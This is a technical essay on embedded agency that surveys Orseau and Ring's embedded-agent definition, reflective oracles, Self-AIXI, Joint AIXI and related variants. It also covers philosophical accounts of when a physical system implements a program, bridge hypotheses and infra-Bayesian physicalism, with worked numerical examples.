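Orseau and Ring offer two ways to imagine such an agent. One is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The environment is the only machine, whereas Hutter's model has two, and it uses the agent's tape like any other work tape. It may read the tape often, rarely or never. There is no special interface, and the agent's bits are part of the environment's internal state. Each additional agent gets its own tape.

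The other picture is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The designer fills in a square of l cells, which measures 100 by 100 if l is 10,000. Any pattern may surround the square.

The square contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best first square is the one whose heart survives the most steps on average. If the square is big enough, the agent may need to learn about its surroundings and respond intelligently.

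For example, let the heart be a block of two by two live cells. Each has three live neighbors, so an undisturbed block lasts forever. Surrounding it with eaters might protect it. An eater is a pattern that can absorb a glider arriving from the right direction and then return to its original shape. A more sophisticated square might detect the gliders and move the heart out of their way. In either case, somebody outside the grid uses the utility function to compare squares, and nothing inside the square has to represent it.

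After the first step, the edge of the square has no special role. The agent may spread, and its core may drift away from the original cells. Orseau and Ring therefore describe πₜ as a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function u evaluates, which can be the whole grid. The agent's survival matters only if u rewards it. If u counts live cells anywhere on the grid, for example, the best first square might turn into a growing pattern and leave no trace of itself.

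### More or less value

Orseau and Ring's definition, unlike AIXI's, doesn't determine which traces an implementation may produce. After the designer has written the first program, π₁, no later πₜ is right or wrong. There is no ideal policy for the program to match, so a refinement mapping would have nothing to map to. The definition assigns a value to each possible first program, so a designer can only compare programs by value.

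Suppose program A earns 1 per step, but after each step the environment overwrites it with probability 0.2. Program B earns 0.5 per step, and the environment overwrites it with probability 0.05. Once overwritten, a program earns nothing more. If every step counts equally, the expected totals are

A: 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/0.2 = 5

B: 0.5 · (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.5/0.05 = 10

B is twice as good. Suppose that A always takes the action AIXI would take while it is intact, and B often doesn't. Under trace inclusion, A has made no mistakes before it is destroyed, and B has made many. Under Orseau and Ring's standard, the designer should still install B.

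The ranking depends on the weights γₜ, which must add up to a finite number in the real definition. With a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.8) ≈ 3.57 and B is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9 · 0.95) ≈ 3.45, so A is slightly better. B is better only if the discount factor is above about 0.91.

Equivalent programs can also differ in value even if nobody reads their code. Suppose an engineer rewrites A so that it takes the same actions but occupies more memory, which gives stray particles more bits to hit. If this raises the probability of overwriting to 0.25, the value falls from 5 to 4. Abadi and Lamport's method wouldn't reveal the loss, because it checks the program's own steps one at a time and they are all correct.

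In one respect the definition removes the need for refinement. No machine can run AIXI, so there is always a gap between it and its implementation. Under this definition, π* is a finite string of bits, and if a designer somehow knew π*, they could load it unchanged. ρ includes the memory chips, the power supply and the cable to the arm. Fetzer's objection then applies to ρ, since no proof can show that ρ describes the real hardware.

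Refinement can still help establish part of a program's value. If a program earns at least 0.5 per step while intact, and the environment overwrites it with probability at most 0.05 per step, it is worth at least 10 when every step counts equally. Given a model of the task, an engineer might be able to prove the earnings bound by refinement. The bound on overwriting is a claim about the world, so evidence for it would have to come from tests. Because ethical properties of AI systems are hard to prove, Hibbard similarly proposes estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible.

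### Is it a theory of agents at all?

Wyeth and Hutter think this framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The final equation would apply equally well to choosing the best 10,000 bits for a music file. Whether the best string is intelligent depends entirely on ρ and u. In an otherwise empty Game of Life grid, a single block of four cells keeps its heart forever and has the highest possible value. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a forum post on measures of this kind, calls the general difficulty the degeneracy problem. For some utility functions, very simple agents that don't model the world are optimal.

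In MIRI's interview, Orseau responded to the concern that the framework loses the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. He agreed that it allows a stone to count as an agent, but said the usual framework does too, since a stone can be described as an agent that ignores its inputs and always gives the same output. This answers the objection about stones but not Wyeth and Hutter's, because AIXI's definition at least describes how an agent should learn and plan, whereas the only general result Orseau and Ring derive about their embedded agents is that none of them is best everywhere.

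The loss of the agent's boundary also worries people. Orseau and Ring ask which part of the computation is the agent, where the agent ends, and what it means for it to live or die, but they leave these questions open. Orseau defends the missing boundary as realistic. In the interview, he asked how anyone could identify an AI system as a single thing if it can duplicate itself and spread over many computers and robots.

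The framework has a clear advantage when an agent is copied, since the window can include every copy and the designer doesn't have to decide which one continues the original. But the designer must still choose how the utility function counts the copies' rewards. With the teleporting agent, it could count only the survivor's rewards or average those of the two copies, and the best program would depend on that choice as much as before.

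Another complaint is that the framework is too hard to use. Orseau answered that if the real world is hard, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". He and Ring aimed for realism and didn't expect easy theorems or algorithms. They also concede that for narrow AI their definition is a step backward from Russell's, because it hides the loop of actions and observations that engineers use to reason about what a system does.

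Orseau said that the traditional framework is fairly safe as long as one can treat the agent's skull and brain as unbreakable, unaging and immune to drugs, heat, acceleration and magnetic fields. The new definition is needed when one of these assumptions fails. It specifies what the designer should maximize but doesn't provide a way to find the program that does so. Trying every program is as impractical here as it is for AIXItl, and with a universal ρ, nobody can compute the exact value of even one program.

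### Writing a program for an unknown computer

The most serious practical gap is ρ. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into the universe we live in, though they add that it evidently lets intelligent patterns last for a long time, partly because skulls protect them. Small errors in ρ can change which program is best. If the probability that the environment overwrites B is 0.15 instead of 0.05, B is worth 3.3 and A is better.

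One could avoid guessing by making ρ a pure simplicity-weighted mixture. The designer would then have to write a program that works without knowing how the computer operates, because the mixture contains environments that treat the same bits as instructions for different processors, covering every possible one, and environments that don't treat them as instructions at all. A forum commenter who raised this problem suggested a special case of Orseau and Ring's framework built around a known computer architecture M. An agent is an initial state of M. A change of state is legal if M's design allows it and illegal otherwise. The simplicity-weighted mixture stays, but each illegal change multiplies a history's weight by a number p between 0 and 1.

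If p is 0, no change can break the machine's rules, and the result is Legg's measure with limited computing resources, so the agent is Cartesian again. If p is 1, the designer knows nothing about the machine. For values in between, the program can rely on its processor while allowing for damage. With p = 0.01, two illegal changes reduce a history's weight by a factor of 10,000, about as much as adding 13 bits to the program that generates it. The agent might even use illegal changes to reprogram itself on a machine with no instruction for that, much as a person who understood the brain well enough could have their own brain altered by surgery.

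Arora and Kulkarni's fault models require a list of possible faults, whereas the commenter allows any fault and makes it improbable.

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* also finds Orseau and Ring's framework too general without constraints on ρ. It proposes to start from the simplicity-weighted mixture and assume that the universe obeyed a model D of the machine for t steps before the program was installed. Bayes's rule then reduces the weight of environments that would probably have departed from D during those steps. Suppose t is a million. An environment in which random faults strike with probability 1 in 10,000 per step would almost certainly have shown one by then, so its weight falls by a factor of more than 10⁴³. An environment with a fault rate of 1 in 10 million keeps about 90 percent of its weight. The longer the trial period, the more reliable the designer assumes the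 machine to be. The trial gives little evidence about faults that only the program's own actions would cause, such as damage from steering its robot into water, because the program wasn't running yet.

### The designer who remains outside

Demski and Garrabrant ask how to formalize choice for an agent like Emmy, who is part of the universe she acts on. Orseau and Ring answer that the only genuine choice is the one made by whoever writes π₁, before the program starts. After that, the environment computes everything. But they acknowledge that the programmers are part of the environment too. The maximum in their definition treats π₁ as a free choice, so it puts the designer outside the environment, where AIXI's definition put the agent.

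This matters when the world that produces a program also affects how well the program does. Suppose engineers are careful in half of all possible universes, where their machines overwrite a program with probability 0.05 per step, and careless in the other half, where the probability is 0.2. Two programs are identical except that one has tidy comments. Each earns 1 per step, so each is worth 20 in a careful universe and 5 in a careless one. Careful engineers install the tidy program 80 percent of the time, and careless engineers install it 20 percent of the time.

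If the designer treats the installation of the tidy program as evidence about the universe, the probability of careful engineers rises to 80 percent, and the program is worth 0.8 · 20 + 0.2 · 5 = 17. The untidy program is worth 8. If the designer instead imagines inserting each program by a miracle, without regard to what came before, both are worth 12.5.

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* defines an evidential measure and a miraculous one, and finds fault with both. The evidential measure rewards programs for tidy comments that do nothing. The miraculous measure favors programs that do badly when somebody has predicted their choices and prepared the world accordingly. The post proposes another measure, under which a program must be the best choice given that the universe is one that gives rise to that program. It leaves open whether any program meets this condition.

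## Does it help if the ideal agent's hypotheses include the agent itself?

Orseau and Ring's definition covers everything that can happen to a program, but it doesn't include an ideal policy that a refinement proof could compare the program with. Several variants of AIXI keep an ideal policy and expand the set of hypotheses the agent considers. If those hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like itself, the ideal agent's definition might already describe an implementation that somebody can modify or destroy. That depends on whether the agent can represent changes to its own program, its own destruction, and limits on its own computing power.

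### An oracle for machines that use the same oracle

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains why an ordinary universal predictor is always more powerful than the worlds it considers. Some of its hypotheses are programs that run forever without output, so it needs a halting oracle to avoid getting stuck on them. But a halting oracle answers questions only about machines that don't have one. Allowing the oracle to give either answer for programs that never halt would not be enough, because a program with access to it could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite.

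A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by sometimes answering at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced it so that game theory could treat players as ordinary parts of the world, no more special than rocks or clouds. Each question has the form "does machine M output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?", where M may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle follows these rules:

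- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is always yes.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is always no.
- Otherwise the oracle may randomize.

A machine could ask the oracle whether its own probability p of outputting 1 is greater than 0.7, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If p were above 0.7, the oracle would always answer yes, and p would be 0. If p were below 0.7, the oracle would always answer no, and p would be 1. So p must be exactly 0.7, where the oracle may randomize, and it answers yes 30 percent of the time.

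The oracle also handles machines that may never halt. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. In the version used in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the oracle picks a number between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers as if M output 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Ten questions, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find that number to within a thousandth without running M.

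Reflective AIXI is AIXI with a hypothesis class of machines that can consult the oracle. To choose between actions α and β, it builds a machine that outputs α with probability ½ · (V(α) − V(β) + 1), where V is the value of each action, and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than ½. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random. Since the agent is itself a machine that consults the oracle, its hypothesis class includes worlds that contain it.

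### An ideal that programs can approach

Game theorists call the underlying difficulty the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian player learns to predict the other players if it gives some positive probability, a grain of truth, to what they do. But the other players are choosing best responses to their own beliefs. Adding those responses to the player's hypotheses changes its best response, which the others must then add to their hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and an optimal response to any reasonable prior over the class.

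In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If either player's choices are predictable, the other can exploit them. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game and see each other's moves will eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the next round will each show heads about half the time. Optimal Bayesian players who don't know the game may be too cautious to explore it, so the theorem for unknown games uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and picks again.

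Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so an anytime algorithm exists for reflective AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved that ordinary AIXI has no such algorithm, although its ε-optimal version does. An engineer could therefore require a program to match reflective AIXI in the limit. However, the program may act on provisional answers that don't obey the oracle's rules. Two computers that stop calculating at different times may also have different oracles, whereas the theorems assume that all players share one. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for people, but more reasonable for an agent that is predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

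Breaking ties between equally good actions also takes more care than it does for AIXI, where any fixed rule works. A deterministic optimal strategy may lie outside the class that Wyeth and colleagues constructed, and the other players would then have no correct hypothesis about it. A faithful implementation has to reproduce the oracle's probabilities, which trace inclusion can't check. Any program that runs on a real computer is in the class, so other agents can learn to predict it, but it can only approximate the ideal.

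### An agent that predicts its own actions

Reflective AIXI can predict agents like itself, but it still plans as if it will choose optimally at every later step. Self-AIXI drops this assumption. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give it a second mixture, ζ (zeta), over policies that it might be following. It learns about its own policy from its past actions, just as it learns about the environment from percepts. AIXI values an action at history h by the best policy that could follow it. Self-AIXI puts ζ in that policy's place and takes

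the action a that maximizes V(ζ, ξ, h a)

Self-AIXI therefore picks the best action for the present step and assumes that it will act as it predicts afterwards. Each choice then becomes evidence about its later ones. Suppose its self-model ζ initially gives equal weight to every frequency of good choices. After 20 good choices in a row, the probability it assigns to the next being good rises from 1/2 to 21/22. In this way the agent's plans can approach AIXI's, although it never searches more than one step ahead.

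Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two main assumptions. One is that the agent's actual policy belongs to the class that ζ mixes. They gave no interesting example of such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues later supplied one using reflective oracles. The other assumption limits how badly the agent can misjudge actions it doesn't take. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap between the best possible value and the value the agent expects from itself must, on average, be less than about 11 percent larger after the worst action than after the action it chooses.

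In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that this second assumption nearly amounts to assuming the conclusion. In his example, an agent on an island could swim to a better one, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI knows that it will choose to swim, so it jumps in. If Self-AIXI gives only a 40 percent probability to its own swimming, jumping is worth 0.4 and it stays. Because it never jumps, it never finds out that it would have swum. Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five simulated environments. The self-predicting one did better in three and equally well in the other two, so excessive doubt about its own future actions didn't make it perform worse than the other agent in these tests.

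### One distribution for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter's Joint AIXI uses one universal mixture for both, predicting actions and percepts as a single sequence. A hypothesis in this mixture gains weight if it predicted the agent's latest action, so the agent's own choices count as evidence about its environment.

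Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions. Joint AIXI can then fail to learn that each percept copies the preceding action. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the percepts so far falls to zero.

They also studied a normalized mixture, which divides each prediction by the total probability of all possible next symbols. For any sequence of actions, its probability for the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment in the class. Together, the two results imply that on the bad sequence, the unnormalized mixture eventually gives the correct percept nearly all of the probability it assigns to percepts, but infinitely often it leaves at least a fixed share of the total probability unassigned. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI keeps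 assigning a substantial probability to dying in a world that only echoes its actions. Normalizing removes this error, but then missing probability can no longer represent death.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open. No computable sequence of actions causes the failure, but joint AIXI's own actions aren't computable, so it might still choose a sequence that does. A reflective oracle removes the problem, because the agent's actions then come from a policy that its hypotheses can describe.

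### Universes that contain similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends joint prediction to many agents. Its hypotheses are *universes*, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions and percepts. The agent mixes these universes and updates their weights after every action and percept. To plan, it keeps the mixture's predictions of percepts, replaces the predictions of its own actions with a policy, and looks for the policy with the highest value. The result is called an embedded best response.

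This requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the mixture gives every possible history a positive probability. If the agent were certain that it would never drop an anvil, the probability of each result of dropping it would be zero divided by zero.

The approach makes the biggest difference when an agent meets a copy of itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent considers two equally likely universes. In one, the other player is a twin that always makes the same choice, and in the other it flips a coin. In both, the agent itself is as likely to cooperate as to defect. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.75, and if it defects, the other player defects with probability 0.75. So

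value of cooperating = 0.75 · 0.6 = 0.45

value of defecting = 0.75 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.40

and the agent cooperates. An agent that didn't treat its choice as evidence would expect cooperation half the time whatever it did. It would value cooperating at 0.3 and defecting at 0.6, so it would defect.

The paper proves that a simplicity-weighted prior always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions. If an agent's shortest program has a million bits, a second copy adds a few bits to the description of the universe, while an unrelated agent of the same size adds about another million. A second theorem shows that if each agent's mixture contains a grain of truth, the agents' behavior approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each policy is nearly a best response to that agent's own beliefs, including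 its beliefs about how similar the others are. These equilibria can include cooperation that a Nash equilibrium rules out.

The paper provides the grain of truth by adapting reflective oracles to universes. It also proves that an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, exists. This is a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor.

Genewein and colleagues write that this framework addresses AIXI's inability to consider itself or other AIXI agents as part of its environment. The framework does let the agent consider others like itself. The agent also includes itself in its beliefs, but not fully in its plans, because an embedded best response discards the agent's predictions about its own later actions.

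### Foreseeing damage

Suppose a universe behaves normally until an anvil hits the steel box, after which the agent's action is "left" forever. A mixture over universes can give this hypothesis weight, and the agent will then predict that it will keep going left after the anvil hits. Whether this prediction affects its plans depends on how the agent determines its later actions when planning.

| Agent | What it predicts | Source of later actions in its plans | Do its plans allow for changes to its own behavior? |
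|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Percepts | Best policy | No |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and actions, separately | Its prediction of itself | Yes |
| Joint AIXI | Percepts and actions, together | Best policy | No |
| Embedded best response | Percepts and actions, together | Best policy | No |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Percepts and actions, together | Its prediction of itself | Yes |

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines a reflective oracle, joint prediction and one-step planning. In one of his examples, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it misbehaves after entering them and account for that before it goes in.

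An agent that predicts its own actions is also a better specification for an imperfect program. Suppose a narrow path is worth 1 if the agent makes 100 correct moves in a row and 0 otherwise, and a wide road is worth 0.5. AIXI takes the path. A program that copies AIXI correctly on 99 percent of steps will probably take the path too, but it will finish with probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so it would do better on the road. An agent that predicts its own error rate values the path at 0.37 and takes the road, so a program that copies this agent's first choice doesn't have to act perfectly afterwards. The drawback is the self-doubt of the agent on the island. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but later marked the proof as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it is unlikely to take.

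Self-reflective AIXI still fails when its wires are crossed. If the wires swap left and right and the record shows what the arm did, the agent keeps choosing left and the arm keeps going right. Wyeth considers this failure fairly reasonable, since a decision theory is supposed to identify the action an agent wants to take if it has control. Wyeth's recomputing agent doesn't have this problem.

All five agents can represent destruction as a state in which the reward is 0 forever. With a reflective oracle, they can't represent it as missing probability, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities when a program never produces output. Wyeth and colleagues note that the oracle may complete them in any way. A hypothesis whose program stops producing output when the anvil lands could therefore become the "ruin" environment under one oracle and the "prize" environment under another. An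 engineer who wants the agent to avoid the anvil would have to examine the oracle as well as the prior.

None of the five can represent limits on its own computing power. Wyeth discusses a game, devised by Nate Soares, in which a box holding ten prizes gives each agent one. An agent can crack the box open and take all ten by doing a very long calculation, but the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent's processor. Soares argued that AIXI can't understand this danger. Wyeth replies that a program approximating AIXI would learn what heats its processor, as long as it controls which calculations it runs. This reply applies to the approximation and not to the ideal agent, whose definition doesn't include a processor. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computing power, because an agent with unlimited computing power never needs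 a calculator or a scratchpad.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a forum post, describes a computable oracle that answers correctly about machines that run for a short enough time, and suggests that it could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl. The agent's computational limit would still be part of its definition, so an environment couldn't slow it down by, for example, disconnecting half its processors.

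### Equals in the next room

Reflective AIXI partly answers Rob's objection that AIXI, unlike a human, can't learn about death by watching its own kind die. It can believe that a second steel box in the next room computes the same policy as itself, and it can watch that box melt and the second robot arm stop. But it still plans as if its own later actions will follow the best policy, so seeing this doesn't lead it to expect that melting its own box would stop it from choosing actions.

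Self-reflective AIXI could make that connection if its hypotheses treat the two boxes alike. This is plausible because simpler universes tend to treat similar things alike, but nobody has shown how much weight such hypotheses would have. Even then, the agent would learn only that melting a box changes which actions follow. A universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions but doesn't have to contain anything that computes them. A hypothesis that models the box's working transistors makes the same predictions as one that lists the same probabilities, so the agent can distinguish them only by their simplicity.

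These hypotheses also never describe the oracle breaking. An anvil can fall on any agent in them, but they all use the same oracle. In Orseau and Ring's final model, by contrast, the environment does all the computing, so any part of the computation can fail. To make the oracle's computation part of the world too, the definition would have to specify which physical events carry out the agent's calculations, which infra-Bayesian physicalism tries to do.

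## When does a physical process count as running the agent's program?

A refinement proof can connect a specification to a program, but an embedded agent also needs a connection between the program and the physical system that runs it. In the counter example, we treated (1, 255) as a state of the machine. A real chip holds electric charges, and somebody has to decide which charges count as which numbers. Fetzer doubted that anyone could prove a chip obeys its description, but even writing the description requires this decision.

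When an anvil lands on the steel box, the box stops running the program, but AIXI's definition and the program's text don't change. The anvil has damaged the link between the program and the machine, which philosophers call implementation. Describing that damage precisely requires an account of what it physically means to run a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that the mathematical theory of computation doesn't cover implementation.

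### Could a rock run AIXI?

On the simple mapping account, a physical system implements a program if one can match its physical states to the program's states so that both occur in the same order. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that by this standard every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. John Searle argued similarly in 1990 that a wall would count as running the word processor WordStar.

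Suppose the toy agent with two left-or-right hypotheses goes left once, gets nothing, and then goes right three times. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because heat and light keep changing it. Call its states during those four steps s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we define "choosing left" as s₁ and "choosing right" as any of the other three, the rock's states match the agent's choices in order.

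If matching physical states to the program's steps were enough, no damage could stop the box from counting as running the program. A melted box also passes through states as it cools, and one could match these to whatever AIXI would have done next. A refinement mapping must leave visible events unchanged, so the melted box doesn't qualify if the visible events are the robot arm's movements. But that condition doesn't restrict how one interprets the hidden calculation.

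Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the matching must also hold for states the system could have been in. If the toy agent had received a reward of 1 on the left, it would have gone left again, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. Chalmers found that this condition is still too weak, because a rock with a clock and an adjustable dial satisfies it for every automaton that takes no input. He therefore also required that a program's state have separate components, like the cells of a memory, and that each component correspond to its own part of the physical system.

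Refinement requires every step of the machine to match a step that the specification allows, while Chalmers requires the converse, that every step of the automaton have a physical counterpart. In a 2001 paper quoted in *When Do Physical Systems Compute?*, Matthias Scheutz argued that implementation should rest on bisimulation, a relation in which each system can match every step of the other. Bisimulation would be too strict between AIXI and a program, because a program may always break ties the same way and so never take some actions that AIXI's definition allows. It fits better between a program and a chip, because the chip should be able to do everything in the program's text.

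### An interrupted run and an idle bystander

Suppose an anvil destroys the box at step 500 of a planned 1,000. If we include the falling anvil when we ask what the box would have done, the box could never have completed the program, so strictly speaking it wasn't running the program even at step 1. It seems more sensible to say that it ran the program for 500 steps. But Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a given program on a given input. The record of those 500 steps is therefore not enough to distinguish the box from a rock, and the difference has to come from what the box would have done with other percepts.

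Suppose a bystander with a magnet would have wiped the disk if the reward at step 200 had been 0. The reward was 1, so she did nothing, and the box did exactly what it would have done without her. But because she was there, the box would not have responded correctly to a reward of 0. By Chalmers's condition, her presence alone seems to have stopped the box from implementing its program.

An engineer can accept this verdict for a refinement proof, which covers every sequence of percepts, because the box would have failed on one of them. The verdict is much less plausible as a description of what the box was doing that day. One could avoid it by asking what the box would have done without outside interference, but that requires saying where the box ends and its surroundings begin, and the definition of an embedded agent includes no such boundary.

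Philosophers haven't settled when a physical process counts as running a program. Kersten (2026), reviewing Neal G. Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, writes that the intuitive difference between a laptop and a bucket of water is harder to justify than one might expect.

### Rules from physics to experience

An agent that models itself as part of the world faces the same problem, because it must work out which physical events correspond to its own percepts. Bensinger, who wrote the dialogue between Xia and Rob, discusses this in his essays on naturalized induction, the project of designing a learner that treats itself as an ordinary physical thing. He calls a rule that connects an agent's experience to physical states a *bridge hypothesis*.

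His example is Cai, an agent that occupies some of the tiles in a grid of colored tiles. Its percepts are colors, which depend on the tiles next to it. A programmer could build in a fixed rule, such as "Cai sees yellow when the tile on its left is yellow". This works until something changes Cai's tiles. If an anvil crushes the sensor, the rule still predicts yellow. If Cai modifies itself so that it perceives its surroundings as smells, no rule about colors can be right.

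Bensinger wants Cai to learn its bridge hypothesis from evidence, as it learns physics. Some of these hypotheses should allow its experiences to end. If Cai learns that its percepts depend on a tile on its left side, it can infer that damage to that tile would make its later actions worse, and protect the tile even if it has never lost a sensor. Bensinger describes what such an agent needs but doesn't provide an algorithm.

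A preference for short hypotheses also helps with Putnam's rock. A rule that reads the agent's percepts from the camera's cable has a fixed length, whereas a rule that reads them from a rock has to list a different physical state for each step. If each entry takes 20 bits, the list takes 20,000 bits for a thousand steps, and it keeps growing.

Kosoy and Appel (2021) say in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that bridge rules create problems of their own. They think such a rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. An agent that relies on one initially considers it about as likely that it is a clump of dust in space as that it is a robot, since the two rules are about equally long. The agent also gives too much weight to strange hypotheses. "All the camera's pixels go black" is a simple event in terms of percepts, so a hypothesis in which physics changes when that happens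 is only slightly longer than one in which physics stays the same. Putting a towel over the camera would then make the agent unsure what happens next. In terms of particles, a black camera image is a very complicated event, so a law of physics that depended on it would need a very long description.

### Beliefs about physics and programs together

Kosoy and Appel's theory does without bridge rules. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a way to analyze learning when one can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An embedded agent is always in this position, because it is too small to contain a full description of its world. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't consider any of them more likely than the others. It chooses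 the policy whose expected loss is lowest in the worst case that the set allows. (Losses replace rewards here, so lower is better.)

The physicalist version uses four objects:

- A *computational universe* is a table that gives an output for every program under consideration. Only one table is correct, and the agent doesn't know which.
- A *physical state* is a description of the world in the terms of some physical theory. It can cover the world's whole history.
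- A *physicalist hypothesis* is a belief about which computational universes go with which physical states.
- The *open set*, written α, contains the computational universes that the physical world leaves open. If every table in α gives a program the same output, the world is running that program.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates α with the product 7 × 9. Suppose α contains one table in which the answer is 16 and another in which it is 42. Then nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

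The *bridge transform* takes a physicalist hypothesis and adds the possible open sets. Leaving out probabilities, a combination of a computational universe y, an open set α and a physical state x passes if

- y is in α, and
- for every y′ in α, the hypothesis allows y′ together with x.

So α can contain two tables only if the agent could swap one for the other without contradicting anything it believes about the physical world.

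### The smallest example

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the only physical fact is whether a lamp is on. There are two computational universes, so α can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}.

| What the agent believes | Open sets that pass | Is the world running the program? |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on exactly when the output is 1 | {0} if the lamp is off, {1} if it is on | Yes |
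| The lamp is always off, and the output could be either | {0}, {1} and {0, 1} | Perhaps |
| The lamp is always off, and the output is 0 | {0} | Yes |

In the first row, {0, 1} fails when the lamp is off, because swapping 0 for 1 makes the output 1 while the lamp is unlit. In the second row, nothing contradicts the swap.

In the third row, oddly, the program counts as running just because the agent knows its output. Kosoy accepts this, and says that the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" is always yes. This result is also why the theory needs sets of distributions. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every output a definite probability, so the full transform, which swaps probabilities in the same way, would treat more or less every program as running. An agent therefore has to leave the outputs of its own program open, without assigning a probability to each.

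The lamp can also be unreliable. Let d be the difference between the probability that the lamp is on when the output is 1 and the probability that it is on when the output is 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that

highest possible probability that the program isn't running = 1 − d

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then d = 0.8. The lamp behaves as if it showed the output 80 percent of the time and flipped a coin otherwise, so the program is running with probability at least 0.8.

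This gives a measure of damage. If a worn connection changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the guarantee falls to 0.2. If somebody cuts the wire, it falls to 0. If somebody instead crosses the wires, so that the lamp is on with probability 0.1 for an output of 1 and 0.9 for an output of 0, the guarantee stays at 0.8. The world still runs the program, because the lamp still depends on its output, but the lamp now usually shows the wrong answer. An engineer therefore has to establish separately that the world runs the program and that it acts on the output correctly.

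The theory treats the agent's response to each history as a separate computation, which helps with the two earlier cases. If an anvil destroys the box at step 500, the world has run the agent's program on the first 500 histories and not on the later ones. The bystander with the magnet makes no difference because she would have interfered only after a reward of 0, and the world never had to run the program on that history. Chalmers considers what the machine would have done with a different input, whereas the result of the bridge transform depends on whether the world would look different if the program's output on the actual input were different.

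The rock is harder to exclude because its behavior doesn't depend on AIXI's output. As with the unconnected lamp in the second row, the transform never rules out that the rock is running the program. Kosoy and Appel defend this by pointing out that a closer look at the world might always reveal small features that depend on further computations.

### Choosing a policy without a percept stream

AIXI's reward is part of its percepts, but a physicalist agent's loss depends on the computational universe and the open set, which means it depends on which programs the world runs and what they output. The agent could therefore care about things it never observes. If it wants gliders in the Game of Life, for example, the relevant computations are those that calculate how the grid develops.

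Evaluating a policy means considering only the cases in which the agent's program gives the outputs that the policy prescribes. Kosoy and Appel apply this condition only to real memories. A remembered history counts as real if the world has run the agent's program on each earlier part of it, the computer worked correctly, and the outputs match the recorded actions. Without this restriction, an agent would be responsible for copies of itself that somebody had started with fake memories, and it could never learn, because learning requires trusting one's memory. They call their definition tentative because they have only one result in its favor.

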